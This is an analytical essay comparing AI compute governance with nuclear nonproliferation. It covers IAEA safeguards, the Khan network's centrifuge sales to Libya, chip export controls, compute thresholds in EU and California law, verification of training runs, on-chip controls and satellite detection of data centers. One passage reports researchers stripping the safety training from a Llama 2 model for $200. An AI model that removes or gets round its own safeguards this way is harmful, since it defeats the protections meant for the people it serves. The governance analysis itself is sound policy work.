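A military unit can download a public model and benefit from a large training run without owning the chips that performed it, but weapons-grade uranium has to be physically produced or acquired. This is one of several differences behind the forum commenter's remark that access to compute is "cheap and unadversarial" compared with access to fissile material. Some of the differences are physical, and others exist because governments chose to guard uranium and plutonium closely and, for a long time, did not guard chips.

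### How states make weapons material

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with its own atomic weight) that readily sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1 percent. Plants usually do this with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift outward, leaving the gas near the center very slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge separates so little that a plant connects thousands of them.

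This process is called *enrichment*. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapon designers generally want about 90 percent. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 4 percent contains 24, and uranium enriched to 90 percent contains one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. A plant that makes reactor fuel therefore removes most of the atoms that would have to be removed to make weapons material, which is why governments worry about even civilian enrichment plants.

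Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it makes up about 1 percent of the used fuel from a power reactor. To extract it, a *reprocessing* plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. This is easier than separating isotopes, but the fuel is so radioactive that operators must work by remote control behind thick shielding.

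### Counting the material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and other checks, called *safeguards*, to verify that states keep their promises not to use civilian nuclear material for weapons. Safeguards rely on a unit called the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This amount allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

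| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

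These times are for a state that has already built its workshops and tested the other parts of the bomb. Inspectors use them to work out how soon they would need to notice a diversion. At 4 percent enrichment, it takes 75 ÷ 0.04 = 1,875 kilograms of uranium to contain 75 kilograms of uranium-235. That is roughly a tenth of the uranium a large power reactor takes in each year.

Inspectors compare the stock that a plant should have with the stock they find:

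unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors can account for sealed fuel assemblies mostly by counting them. But a reprocessing plant handles liquids and powders, which staff must measure, and every measurement has an error. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore can't rule out from the accounts alone that someone has taken enough for a bomb, and they also use cameras, seals and samples. Chips are easier to account for because they come in whole units with serial numbers.

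The methods of concealment are similar, though. The IAEA's examples include false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another facility for an inspection. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used replica servers in much the same way.

How closely the IAEA checks nuclear material depends on which state holds it. Most states have a comprehensive agreement that covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, including any they fail to declare. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty offer lists of facilities, and the IAEA picks which facilities to inspect. Even under a comprehensive agreement, the full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they don't cover mines or ore processing. States can also ask the agency to exempt very small amounts, such as a gram or less in a measuring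 instrument.

Exporting governments add their own controls. The Zangger Committee, a group of parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, keeps a "trigger list" of materials and equipment that members may export to a state without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA safeguards the nuclear material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar list and another for dual-use goods that could help a weapons program. Each government issues its own licenses, as with the Wassenaar lists for computers.

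### Libya's secret order for centrifuges

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and suppliers' names home to Pakistan, whose weapons program then bought many of its parts from European firms. Khan and his associates later sold the technology to other countries.

Libya, one of the buyers, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could not openly order an enrichment plant for weapons, so it turned to Khan's network for about 10,000 centrifuges. A middleman in Dubai arranged for a factory in Malaysia to make many of the parts. The factory's owner said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, American and British intelligence services traced a shipment from Dubai to a German-owned freighter, the *BBC China*. The ship's owner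 agreed to divert it to an Italian port, where officials removed the centrifuge parts. In December, Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons program.

Libya's order for an enrichment plant meets all four tests of adversarial access. Reputable sellers would have refused the order, and the request would have aroused suspicion. Libya had to conceal both the buyer and the purpose, and states stopped the delivery. Adversarial access can still succeed, however. The network had operated for years before this seizure, and Libya had already received other centrifuges and parts.

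The network also supplied Libya with drawings for a bomb, but they were of little use without enriched uranium. The forum's skeptics would have predicted the same for someone who had only the plans for a reactor.

### The compute-uranium analogy

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the production chains for enriched uranium and AI models. Mines and mills turn ore into uranium concentrate, which an enrichment plant turns into reactor fuel or weapons material. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that may or may not be dangerous. Both chains have stages that are slow, expensive and possible to monitor.

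A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is where the processing happens. A data center then corresponds to an enrichment plant, and data is the material being processed. In this version of the analogy, a smuggled server resembles the cargo of the *BBC China* more than it resembles stolen uranium.

It also makes sense of a limit on the number of chips. Nonproliferation specialists worry about *breakout time*, the least time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. More centrifuges shorten it. The equivalent for AI is

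training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip).

BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP for rented computing works like a limit on enrichment capacity, because it slows training runs, which gives officials more time to notice them.

Sastry and colleagues find the comparison encouraging because governments have managed nuclear material for decades with records, inspections and export controls. No terrorist has used a nuclear weapon, which they think is probably partly due to these controls. They concede that the system grew out of successive crises rather than a plan, and that it failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

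### Where the comparison fails

The next table compares the two inputs. It treats enriched uranium and plutonium together as weapons material.

| Property | Weapons material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Four companies sell nearly all commercial enrichment | One company makes most leading chips, and many firms resell them |
| Lawful civilian buyers | Power companies, research reactors and a few others | Almost any company, university or person outside the restricted countries |
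| Different grade for dangerous use | Usually, for uranium | No |
| Amount needed | A few kilograms to tens of kilograms, stable over time | Often thousands of chips, falling over time for a given task |
| Detectability | Gives off radiation, though shielding can hide it | No distinctive signal in a crate, but much heat and power use in a data center |
| Obsolescence | None that matters | Loses much of its value within a few years |
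| Rental | Plants enrich uranium for customers but must ship the product | Users can send data and collect the model over the internet |
| Copying the product | Impossible | Nearly free |

The biggest problem for chip controls is probably that chips, unlike uranium, don't come in separate grades for civilian and weapons use. Inspectors who find 90 percent enriched uranium in a power station know something is wrong, because the reactor has no use for it. Plutonium is less clear-cut, since the IAEA counts 8 kilograms of nearly any plutonium as a "significant quantity", including the kind that power reactors produce. An H100 that trains a weather model is identical to one that trains a model for cyberattacks, so chip rules have to rely on what the buyer is expected to do, which officials can't measure.

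Sastry and colleagues point out that border officers can use radiation to detect uranium and plutonium, but not chips. Radiation helps only modestly with highly enriched uranium, which emits little of it and is easy to shield. Large data centers are harder to hide than chips or fissile material. Four thousand eight-chip H100 servers draw about 40 megawatts at full load, as much as a small town. A utility company will know about a data center that size, but not what it is computing.

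Chips become obsolete, which helps the governments that control their export. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so material stolen in 1990 is as dangerous today as it was then. A chip smuggled in 2022 still works, but it falls further behind every year, so a laboratory that wants to keep up must smuggle newer chips and risk getting caught each time. However, models already trained on the older chips don't degrade as the chips become outdated.

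Enrichment companies, like cloud providers, sell a service. A power company can deliver natural uranium, pay for the enrichment and take away the fuel. But the plant's operator knows exactly how far the uranium has been enriched, and the customer has to move tonnes of metal or gas to collect it. A cloud provider may not know what its customer is training, and the customer can collect the finished model through an ordinary data transfer. This is why chip controls needed a separate rule for rentals, while nuclear controls can track the material.

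### A fixed quantity and a changing one

For decades, the IAEA has used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a warning threshold. Some experts think that a skilled designer would need much less. But physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs, and new equipment doesn't change that amount by a factor of ten. As solid metal, 25 kilograms would take up about 1.3 liters.

Compare a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which the January 2025 rule would have controlled a model's weights. Ninety days have about 7.8 million seconds, and an H100 at 40 percent utilization performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Finishing the run in that time needs

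10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 H100s.

At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $800 million. With Nvidia's newer B200s, the same run needs only about 14,000 chips.

The number of chips needed for the run keeps falling. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a chip three years newer than the H100 is 4.3 times as fast, so the run needs about 7,500. Methods improve too. If they halved the operations needed for a given level of ability each year, developers could match the original model after three years with an eighth of the operations, using about 900 of the faster chips. The halving is an illustrative assumption, but even a much slower rate would make a fixed limit steadily less effective at keeping that ability out of reach.

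Meanwhile the leading companies will probably use far more than 10^26 FLOP, so a rival that reaches this level will still be behind them. Their lead matters more when the concern is military advantage over a rival. It does little to reduce the danger that the rival's model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that depends on what the model itself can do.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues as one of its main objections that the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. With nuclear weapons, what matters is mainly whether a country has one, because even an old, crude weapon transforms its position. The commentary allows that superintelligence might be an exception by giving its creator a lasting lead, but it calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

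This is a good reason not to expect AI to have a single number equivalent to the significant quantity for uranium, but a weaker reason to give up on controlling chips, because incomplete controls can still be useful.

### Copying a finished model

Copying a model costs almost nothing, whereas a second bomb needs another load of enriched uranium, which takes as much work to produce as the first. At one byte per weight, the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 70 gigabytes, or 560 gigabits. A connection that carries one gigabit per second can transfer it in less than ten minutes.

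The recipient needs far less hardware than the thousands of H100s the developer used. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single chip can just about hold the finished weights and answer questions. Someone with moderate skill can also train the copy further for a new purpose, at a small fraction of the original cost.

Sastry and colleagues consider this a serious limit of their analogy. Published information about bomb design has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test a copy until August 1949, largely because it first had to build a reactor and make the plutonium. A spy who steals a model's weights in 2026 can use them the same day on available hardware.

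Published weights make Hoffman's worry in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* more serious than it was in 2017, because they give people the AI itself. Hoffman wrote about published research, which readers could turn into AI only with more work and computing. One commenter replied that two senior people at OpenAI had "explicitly said they'd not release dangerous stuff in the future". Hoffman thought such assurances conflicted with the company's public message of openness and deserved little trust.

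The abandoned January 2025 rule would have treated closed weights somewhat like enriched uranium. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes how the rule would have covered models trained in the United States or trained abroad with controlled American chips. BIS would have presumptively approved exports to close allies and denied most others. But once a developer has published a model, export licensing can't be used to recover the copies.

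If 25 kilograms of fissile material are lost, nuclear controls can still protect the rest. But a model's weights can be copied, so one leak can supply everyone, and controls on weights may have to prevent even the first. Once a model is public, access to chips still determines how many copies someone can run and who can train its successor.

### A few companies make the chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's leading AI chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. If any one of these suppliers refuses a customer, that customer will struggle to make a competitive AI chip.

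Nuclear supply is less concentrated than chip supply, at least for equipment. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas some steps in chipmaking depend on one company. This difference supports the analogy between chips and fissile material, and even suggests that chips are easier to control.

Chip production is concentrated, but once chips leave the factory, they pass to distributors and resellers. Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors keep checking material after it is sold, until it is used up or no longer usable. Most chips are not yet subject to any comparable checks.

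To control the factories, the United States also needs the Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese governments to cooperate, or at least not to resist American rules that cover their companies. China is a large market for these companies. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have commercial interests too, but no nuclear exporter wants to be known for selling the means to make bombs.

According to AI Frontiers, the concentration is also temporary, because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up and slightly less advanced methods are already spreading. Nuclear technology, the commentary argues, depends instead on finite and geographically concentrated raw materials.

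The contrast between AI chips and fissile material is overdrawn. More than a dozen countries mine uranium, and the IAEA doesn't apply full safeguards to ore because it is so far from being weapons material. The bottleneck is the ability to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which, like chipmaking, depends on knowledge and precise machinery. Pakistan gained the ability to enrich uranium by copying a European design and buying parts. If only permanent bottlenecks were worth guarding, enrichment wouldn't be worth guarding either.

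A temporary delay may still be a long one. Huawei is short of memory and produces little compared with Nvidia, which suggests that China will not match the foreign suppliers within the next year or two. After Khan came home in 1975, Pakistan took about a decade to become capable of building a nuclear weapon, and opponents of proliferation considered that delay valuable.

### What the critics leave standing

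AI Frontiers has two other objections. One is that AI is useful in nearly every part of the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and most people associate the technology with weapons. This is hard to dispute, and it means that refusing a country AI chips can hold back its hospitals, banks and universities, whereas refusing it enriched uranium may affect a few reactors.

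The AI Frontiers commentary's other objection is that AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium, and it cites large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China as evidence. But smuggling alone doesn't prove this, because Khan's network smuggled centrifuges and the commentary still counts nuclear technology as controllable. The strength of this evidence depends on how many chips get through, which nobody knows. However, restricted servers have sold in China for several times their price elsewhere, which would make little sense if chips were impossible to withhold. The commentary is more convincing when it argues that better algorithms can replace some of the computing power and that models will spread anyway.

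The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. The AI Frontiers article acknowledges that an export control can give a country time before competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues write that controls on compute may affect when people get a capability rather than whether they do, and that society will have to use the delay to prepare. They disagree mainly about institutions. The AI Frontiers article favors bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and warns that an agency modeled on the IAEA could draw effort away from them.

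*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz found that many of them use the comparison in ways that don't require the technologies to be alike. They use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence and arms control, to identify what is likely to fail, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once considered similar ones. In her view, researchers can still learn from a nuclear policy that wouldn't work for AI if studying it makes clear why it wouldn't.

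Her selection of papers favors this conclusion, because people who think the comparison is useless rarely write the kind she included. She chose only works that explicitly use the nuclear domain to make a point about AI, and left out those that made no recommendations or barely engaged with a nuclear case. But her distinction is sound and answers part of the criticism, since the differences between chips and uranium are a strong reason not to copy the IAEA's rules but a weak reason not to study them.

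Hatz also reports Mauricio Baker's (2023) argument that verifying an AI agreement might be no harder than the nuclear tasks inspectors have already managed, provided that verification focuses on hardware. Chips are easy to count, which fits this view, but there is a limit to what counting them can achieve because models are easy to copy.

### The forum claim, divided

In April 2017 the commenter was right about nearly everyone. Two months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They trained the larger version in three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips, using about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. A university department could have afforded that, and no seller would have asked why it wanted the chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes more than four million times as much computation.

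Access to fast chips was already adversarial for some Chinese institutions when the commenter called it unadversarial. In 2015 the Commerce Department had put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List because of suspected nuclear weapons work, and had stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade the Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer.

The controls since 2022 have extended this treatment to whole countries and to companies headquartered there. The next table shows how the four tests apply to some typical orders at the end of 2026.

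| Buyer and order | Do sellers refuse? | Does the attempt arouse suspicion? | Must the buyer hide? | Does a state try to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company, 5,000 H100s for Virginia | No | No | No | No |
| Malaysian company, 5,000 H100s for its own data center | Until it has a license | Questions about its customers | No | Possibly |
| Chinese company, rental of 500 H100s at a large site abroad with no other restricted customers | No | Questions about its owners | No | No |
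| Chinese company, 5,000 Blackwell chips for Shanghai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power company, reactor fuel | No | No | No | No, but inspectors track the fuel |
| Private person, 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth and sixth rows have the same answers, so getting chips is no longer "unadversarial" for a Chinese company that wants thousands of the best ones. It remains unadversarial for an American company and largely so for buyers in allied countries. Restricted buyers can still get modest amounts of computing openly. "Cheap" is now less accurate than "unadversarial", because training a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

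The fifth row shows that the other half of the claim also needs qualifying. Power companies routinely buy uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Fissile material was also easier to get in the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States supplied highly enriched uranium to research reactors in dozens of countries under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program. Iran received about five kilograms in 1967 for a reactor in Tehran. The US government later spent decades trying to get such material back.

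Access to uranium and AI chips became adversarial for some buyers when a government changed its mind about who should have them, though the goods themselves had not changed. An Iranian order for uranium was acceptable in 1967 but later became unthinkable. A Chinese company could buy Nvidia's A100 as an ordinary customer until the autumn of 2022, when it began to need a license.

Physical properties determine how well denying access works and how much harm it does. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so governments can refuse almost everyone without much harm. It doesn't become obsolete and can't be copied, so withholding it remains useful. Chips have millions of ordinary users, and the results of their computation can be sent abroad over a network, so equally strict controls would do more harm and achieve less. It does help governments that chip production is concentrated and that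 a large training run needs many chips.

American governments have so far used that advantage only against foreign buyers.

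## Governing AI through computing power

An American company can buy as many AI chips as it can afford, and export controls don't require it to say what they are for. Almost all these buyers have lawful purposes, so a government that wanted more control couldn't refuse them all, but it could track large concentrations of chips, attach conditions to their use, or deny chips to certain buyers. Researchers call this *compute governance*, which means using control over computing power, or knowledge of it, to steer how people develop and use AI.

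The approach works best if it exempts small buyers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, and less than 1 percent of the most advanced ones. A law that covers only large groups of AI chips would leave out phones, gaming computers and nearly all other computing devices.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues name three things that compute can help a government do. They disagree among themselves about which particular measures would be desirable.

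*Visibility* means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. One proposal is an international registry where chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip. Regulators could then see how much computing power each owner holds. The registry would also attract spies, and an oppressive government could misuse it.

*Allocation* means influencing who gets computing power, and when. Export controls do this by denying chips to some buyers, and public supercomputers by giving time to researchers who couldn't afford to rent the machines. A more ambitious proposal is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market price and release them gradually. If the reserve's managers thought AI was advancing too fast, they might let buyers take half of each order and hold the rest for at least six months. The reserve would be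 expensive, since the stored chips would lose value, and it would give a few officials power over a whole field of technology.

*Enforcement* means preventing or punishing violations of the rules. Cloud companies already suspend customers who break their terms. A regulator could also use access to chips to enforce its rules. For example, it could require a developer to submit an independent audit of its model before a cloud company rents the developer enough chips for a large deployment.

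### Compute thresholds

Several governments have adopted compute thresholds to decide which developers a rule should cover. A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. It is usually set as the total number of operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate in advance from the number of weights and tokens. The table gives the main thresholds in force in the European Union and California.

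| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under guidelines of July 2025 | 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate text, images or video | Basic duties for general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk": the developer must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 FLOP | The developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state |
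| The same act, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 10^26 FLOP | The developer must also publish and follow a safety framework |

The guidelines behind the lower European threshold are not binding, and a developer can try to rebut the presumption attached to the higher one (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example needed 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer would have the basic European duties but not the additional ones, and no duties under the California thresholds.

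The federal government had its own reporting threshold for about fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters with a speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sees the order as proof that such reporting is practicable. That overstates the case for the part about cloud companies, because the Commerce Department never finalized the rule it proposed to carry out that part.

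### Why a threshold is only a first filter

Officials can use a training-compute threshold to decide which models to examine. This is useful because models trained with more computing power are generally more capable, and because a developer knows how much computing power it will use before the model exists. Finding out whether a model is dangerous requires testing it, which takes much longer.

Compute is a poor measure of danger in specialized fields. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A model of similar size that helped to design pathogens could be far more dangerous than a much larger model that forecasts the weather. The 2023 executive order allowed for this by setting the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth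 of its general threshold.

A model can also change after training. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computing. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a single chip and $200 to remove the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation. Ansari points out that the small model may fall below a computing threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model above it. California's law partly deals with these problems by counting later fine-tuning toward a model's total computing, and a regulator could also count the large model's training.

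Thresholds also go out of date, and whether to raise or lower them depends on their purpose. The computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a model that led the field with 10^25 FLOP would have used a sixteenth as much as the leader two years later. One group of researchers has recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP for this reason. But methods also improve, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same amount two years ago. A government that wants to watch the leading developers should raise its threshold over time, while one worried about a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, should lower it.

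### Checking what chips compute

The European threshold and the revoked American one both rely on figures that developers report themselves. According to Ansari, neither government set up an independent way to verify those figures.

Cloud companies have the most convenient evidence. They already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips connect to one another, because they need this to prepare the bill. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. Even at full speed, the chips can perform only

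1,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

A cloud company can use its records to confirm that a customer has not carried out a training run of 10^26 operations, without looking at the customer's data. Software can also recognize training from patterns in power use and network traffic. In tests it was 95 percent accurate across ten types of model, but researchers have not tested it systematically on customers who try to disguise their workloads. A cloud company's records don't cover chips that a developer owns or rents from another company.

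For a developer's own data center, an inspector can count the chips and confirm that they are running or switched off. Looking at a rack of servers doesn't reveal what they are computing, though. To check that, inspectors could re-run some of the work. Yonadav Shavit, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, proposed a method in 2023 that would work roughly like this:

1. During training, software on the chips saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals and calculates a short digital fingerprint of each copy.
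2. The chips store the fingerprints or send them to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The developer later gives the inspectors the saved weights, the data and the training program.
4. The inspectors repeat some of the intervals and check that each one produces the weights the developer saved.

If a run has 1,000 intervals and inspectors repeat 30 of them, they need 3 percent of the original computing. If a tenth of the intervals were false, inspectors would have about a 4 percent chance of missing the problem, as with the random return requests for chips. Chips round numbers slightly differently each time they do the same work, so inspectors must accept a close match, which might allow some cheating. The developer also has to show its weights and data to someone, so Shavit suggested doing the checks on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

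Inspectors can't find undeclared work by repeating declared work, so they would also compare the declared total with what the chips could have done. Ten thousand H100s perform about 10^25 operations in a month at 40 percent utilization. If the developer's declared work adds up to 6 × 10^24, the developer has to explain what the chips did for the rest of the time. It may have a good explanation, such as breakdowns.

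### Controls inside the chip

Some researchers want to build part of the checking into the chips. In one design, by James Petrie, a chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. A regulator renews the allowance by sending a digital license. Without a license, the blocks eventually stop parts of the chip from working. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add protection against physical attacks.

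Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. The processor counts the chip's operations, keeps records that a regulator can trust, and erases its secret keys if someone opens the enclosure. This design is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it might slow the chip because all its data would have to pass through the processor.

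According to Ansari, nobody has manufactured either design or tested it against physical attacks. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) describe a way to slow a chip by up to 80 percent instead of switching it off, but they tested it only in simulation. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's own software.

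Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 mechanisms and rated how close each was to being used. The table shows the mechanisms most directly related to checking or controlling computing.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Cloud billing records, rough detection from power use, physical inspection, suspension of cloud accounts, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
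| Needs research and development | Operation counters that regulators can trust, proof of what a training run did, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve, networking limits built into chips |

The ratings are one researcher's judgment of published work, so they may not reflect what chipmakers or intelligence agencies have done in secret. They suggest that a government could regulate its own cloud companies now, but that much of what rival governments would need to trust each other doesn't exist yet. The main exception is physical inspection, which is ready now and which nuclear inspectors have relied on for decades.

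Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop controls built into chips, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work had begun in 2026, the controls would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks governments may lose the power to impose them sometime between 2032 and 2036, as chipmaking spreads to more countries. These dates are rough, and the millions of chips already sold will lack such controls.

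The controls wouldn't have to be unbreakable. A government with a specialized laboratory could probably alter a single chip, but altering thousands would be extremely expensive. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave marks that inspectors can find later.

### Finding hidden chips

All these checks require inspectors to know where the chips are. In their paper on enforcing international agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory into monitored buildings, and finding undeclared chips.

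They consider the first two tasks manageable even if an agreement covers very small amounts of computing. Inspectors who can't tell what a monitored data center is doing can ask for a shutdown, and cutting the power stops every chip in the building. New chips can be tracked because so few companies make them, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Finding hidden chips is the task that fails first, because a smaller amount of computing fits into a smaller and more ordinary building.

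Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s use. An AI data center that uses this much power needs much more cooling equipment than neighboring buildings. At a tenth of the power, its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one researcher's image-recognition program, which found every data center above that level and missed the four below it. A better program or an intelligence agency might be able to detect smaller ones.

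The difficulty an agreement faces therefore depends on its threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals from 2025 that would ban training runs above a set number of operations. The limit is 10^24 in the proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues, 10^25 in the one by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in the two by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre. The next table converts these limits and the legal thresholds into the number of H100s needed to reach them in a year at 40 percent utilization.

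| Operations | H100s needed for a year | Approximate power | Where the level appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 8 | 8 kilowatts | EU basic duties |
| 10^24 | 80 | 80 kilowatts | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues |
| 10^25 | 800 | 0.8 megawatts | EU systemic risk, ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 8 megawatts | California |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 80 megawatts | Bans proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre |

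The smallest site that satellites can reliably find performs about 10^26 operations in a year and could complete a run of 10^24 in three days. A site with ten servers, holding 80 H100s in total, could do the same run in a year. At the 30 percent utilization that Sastry and colleagues assume, it would take about 107 H100s. The ten servers use about as much electricity as a medium-sized shop or office building, and power companies have millions of such customers. Satellites could therefore help enforce a ban at 10^27 operations but would be nearly useless for one at 10^24.

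These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they don't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Sales records, employees and whistleblowers can help find sites that satellites miss. Epoch AI, for example, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. But its public survey of large data centers has located only about 15 percent of all the chips. Small sites also employ few people who might report them.

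If governments could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. After that, the undeclared chips would gradually fall behind newer ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection fails first, but their analysis covers technology and leaves out politics. A country that expelled its inspectors would put every monitored chip out of their reach at once, and finding the buildings would then be easier than regaining access to the chips.

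### Whether denial weakens an agreement

American export controls limit other countries' access to chips but don't restrict what American developers train. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would place the same limits on all its members. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban training above 10^24 operations, monitor training above 10^22, and cover groups of chips as powerful as 16 H100s. Chips would have to be kept in monitored buildings, and factories would have to stop production if nobody could track their output. Training the example model with 70 billion weights took more than six times the permitted number of operations. Companies were already training models of that size in 2024, so governments would have to ask their own leading companies to stop the large-scale training that put them ahead.

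If one country denies chips to another, such an agreement could become harder to reach. A country that can't buy foreign chips has more reason to build its own factories, and a separate Chinese supply chain would be much harder for outsiders to track. Ansari cites a mathematical model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation and very loose ones allow persistent evasion. The model doesn't show that this has happened. Huawei's output has so far been falling relative to Nvidia's, so the effect may take many years to appear.

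Chips already smuggled into China are a more immediate problem. Members of an agreement would struggle to find them, because their owners have had good reason to keep false records or none. To get the chips declared, members would probably have to promise not to punish the owners.

Denying chips can also help, because it gives the United States something to offer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked partly this way, promising countries help with civilian nuclear power if they accepted safeguards. Washington could offer China more chips in return for inspections of how it uses them, though the January 2026 policy on the H200 makes no such offer. An agreement would also need some denial of its own. The proposal by Scher and colleagues includes export controls on AI chips and limits on cloud access for countries that don't join, because a developer could otherwise move its work to one of them.

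Export controls and an agreement can coexist if the excluded country can gain access to computing power by accepting checks. A country that expects to be refused whatever it does has little reason to let inspectors in.

Negotiation would also take time. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) pointed out that the first American plan for international control of nuclear material came in 1946, eleven years before the IAEA started. They expected resistance from allies as well as rivals. A French government commission had already complained that the 2023 executive order reinforced American dominance by slowing the development of AI abroad.

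### Objections and replies

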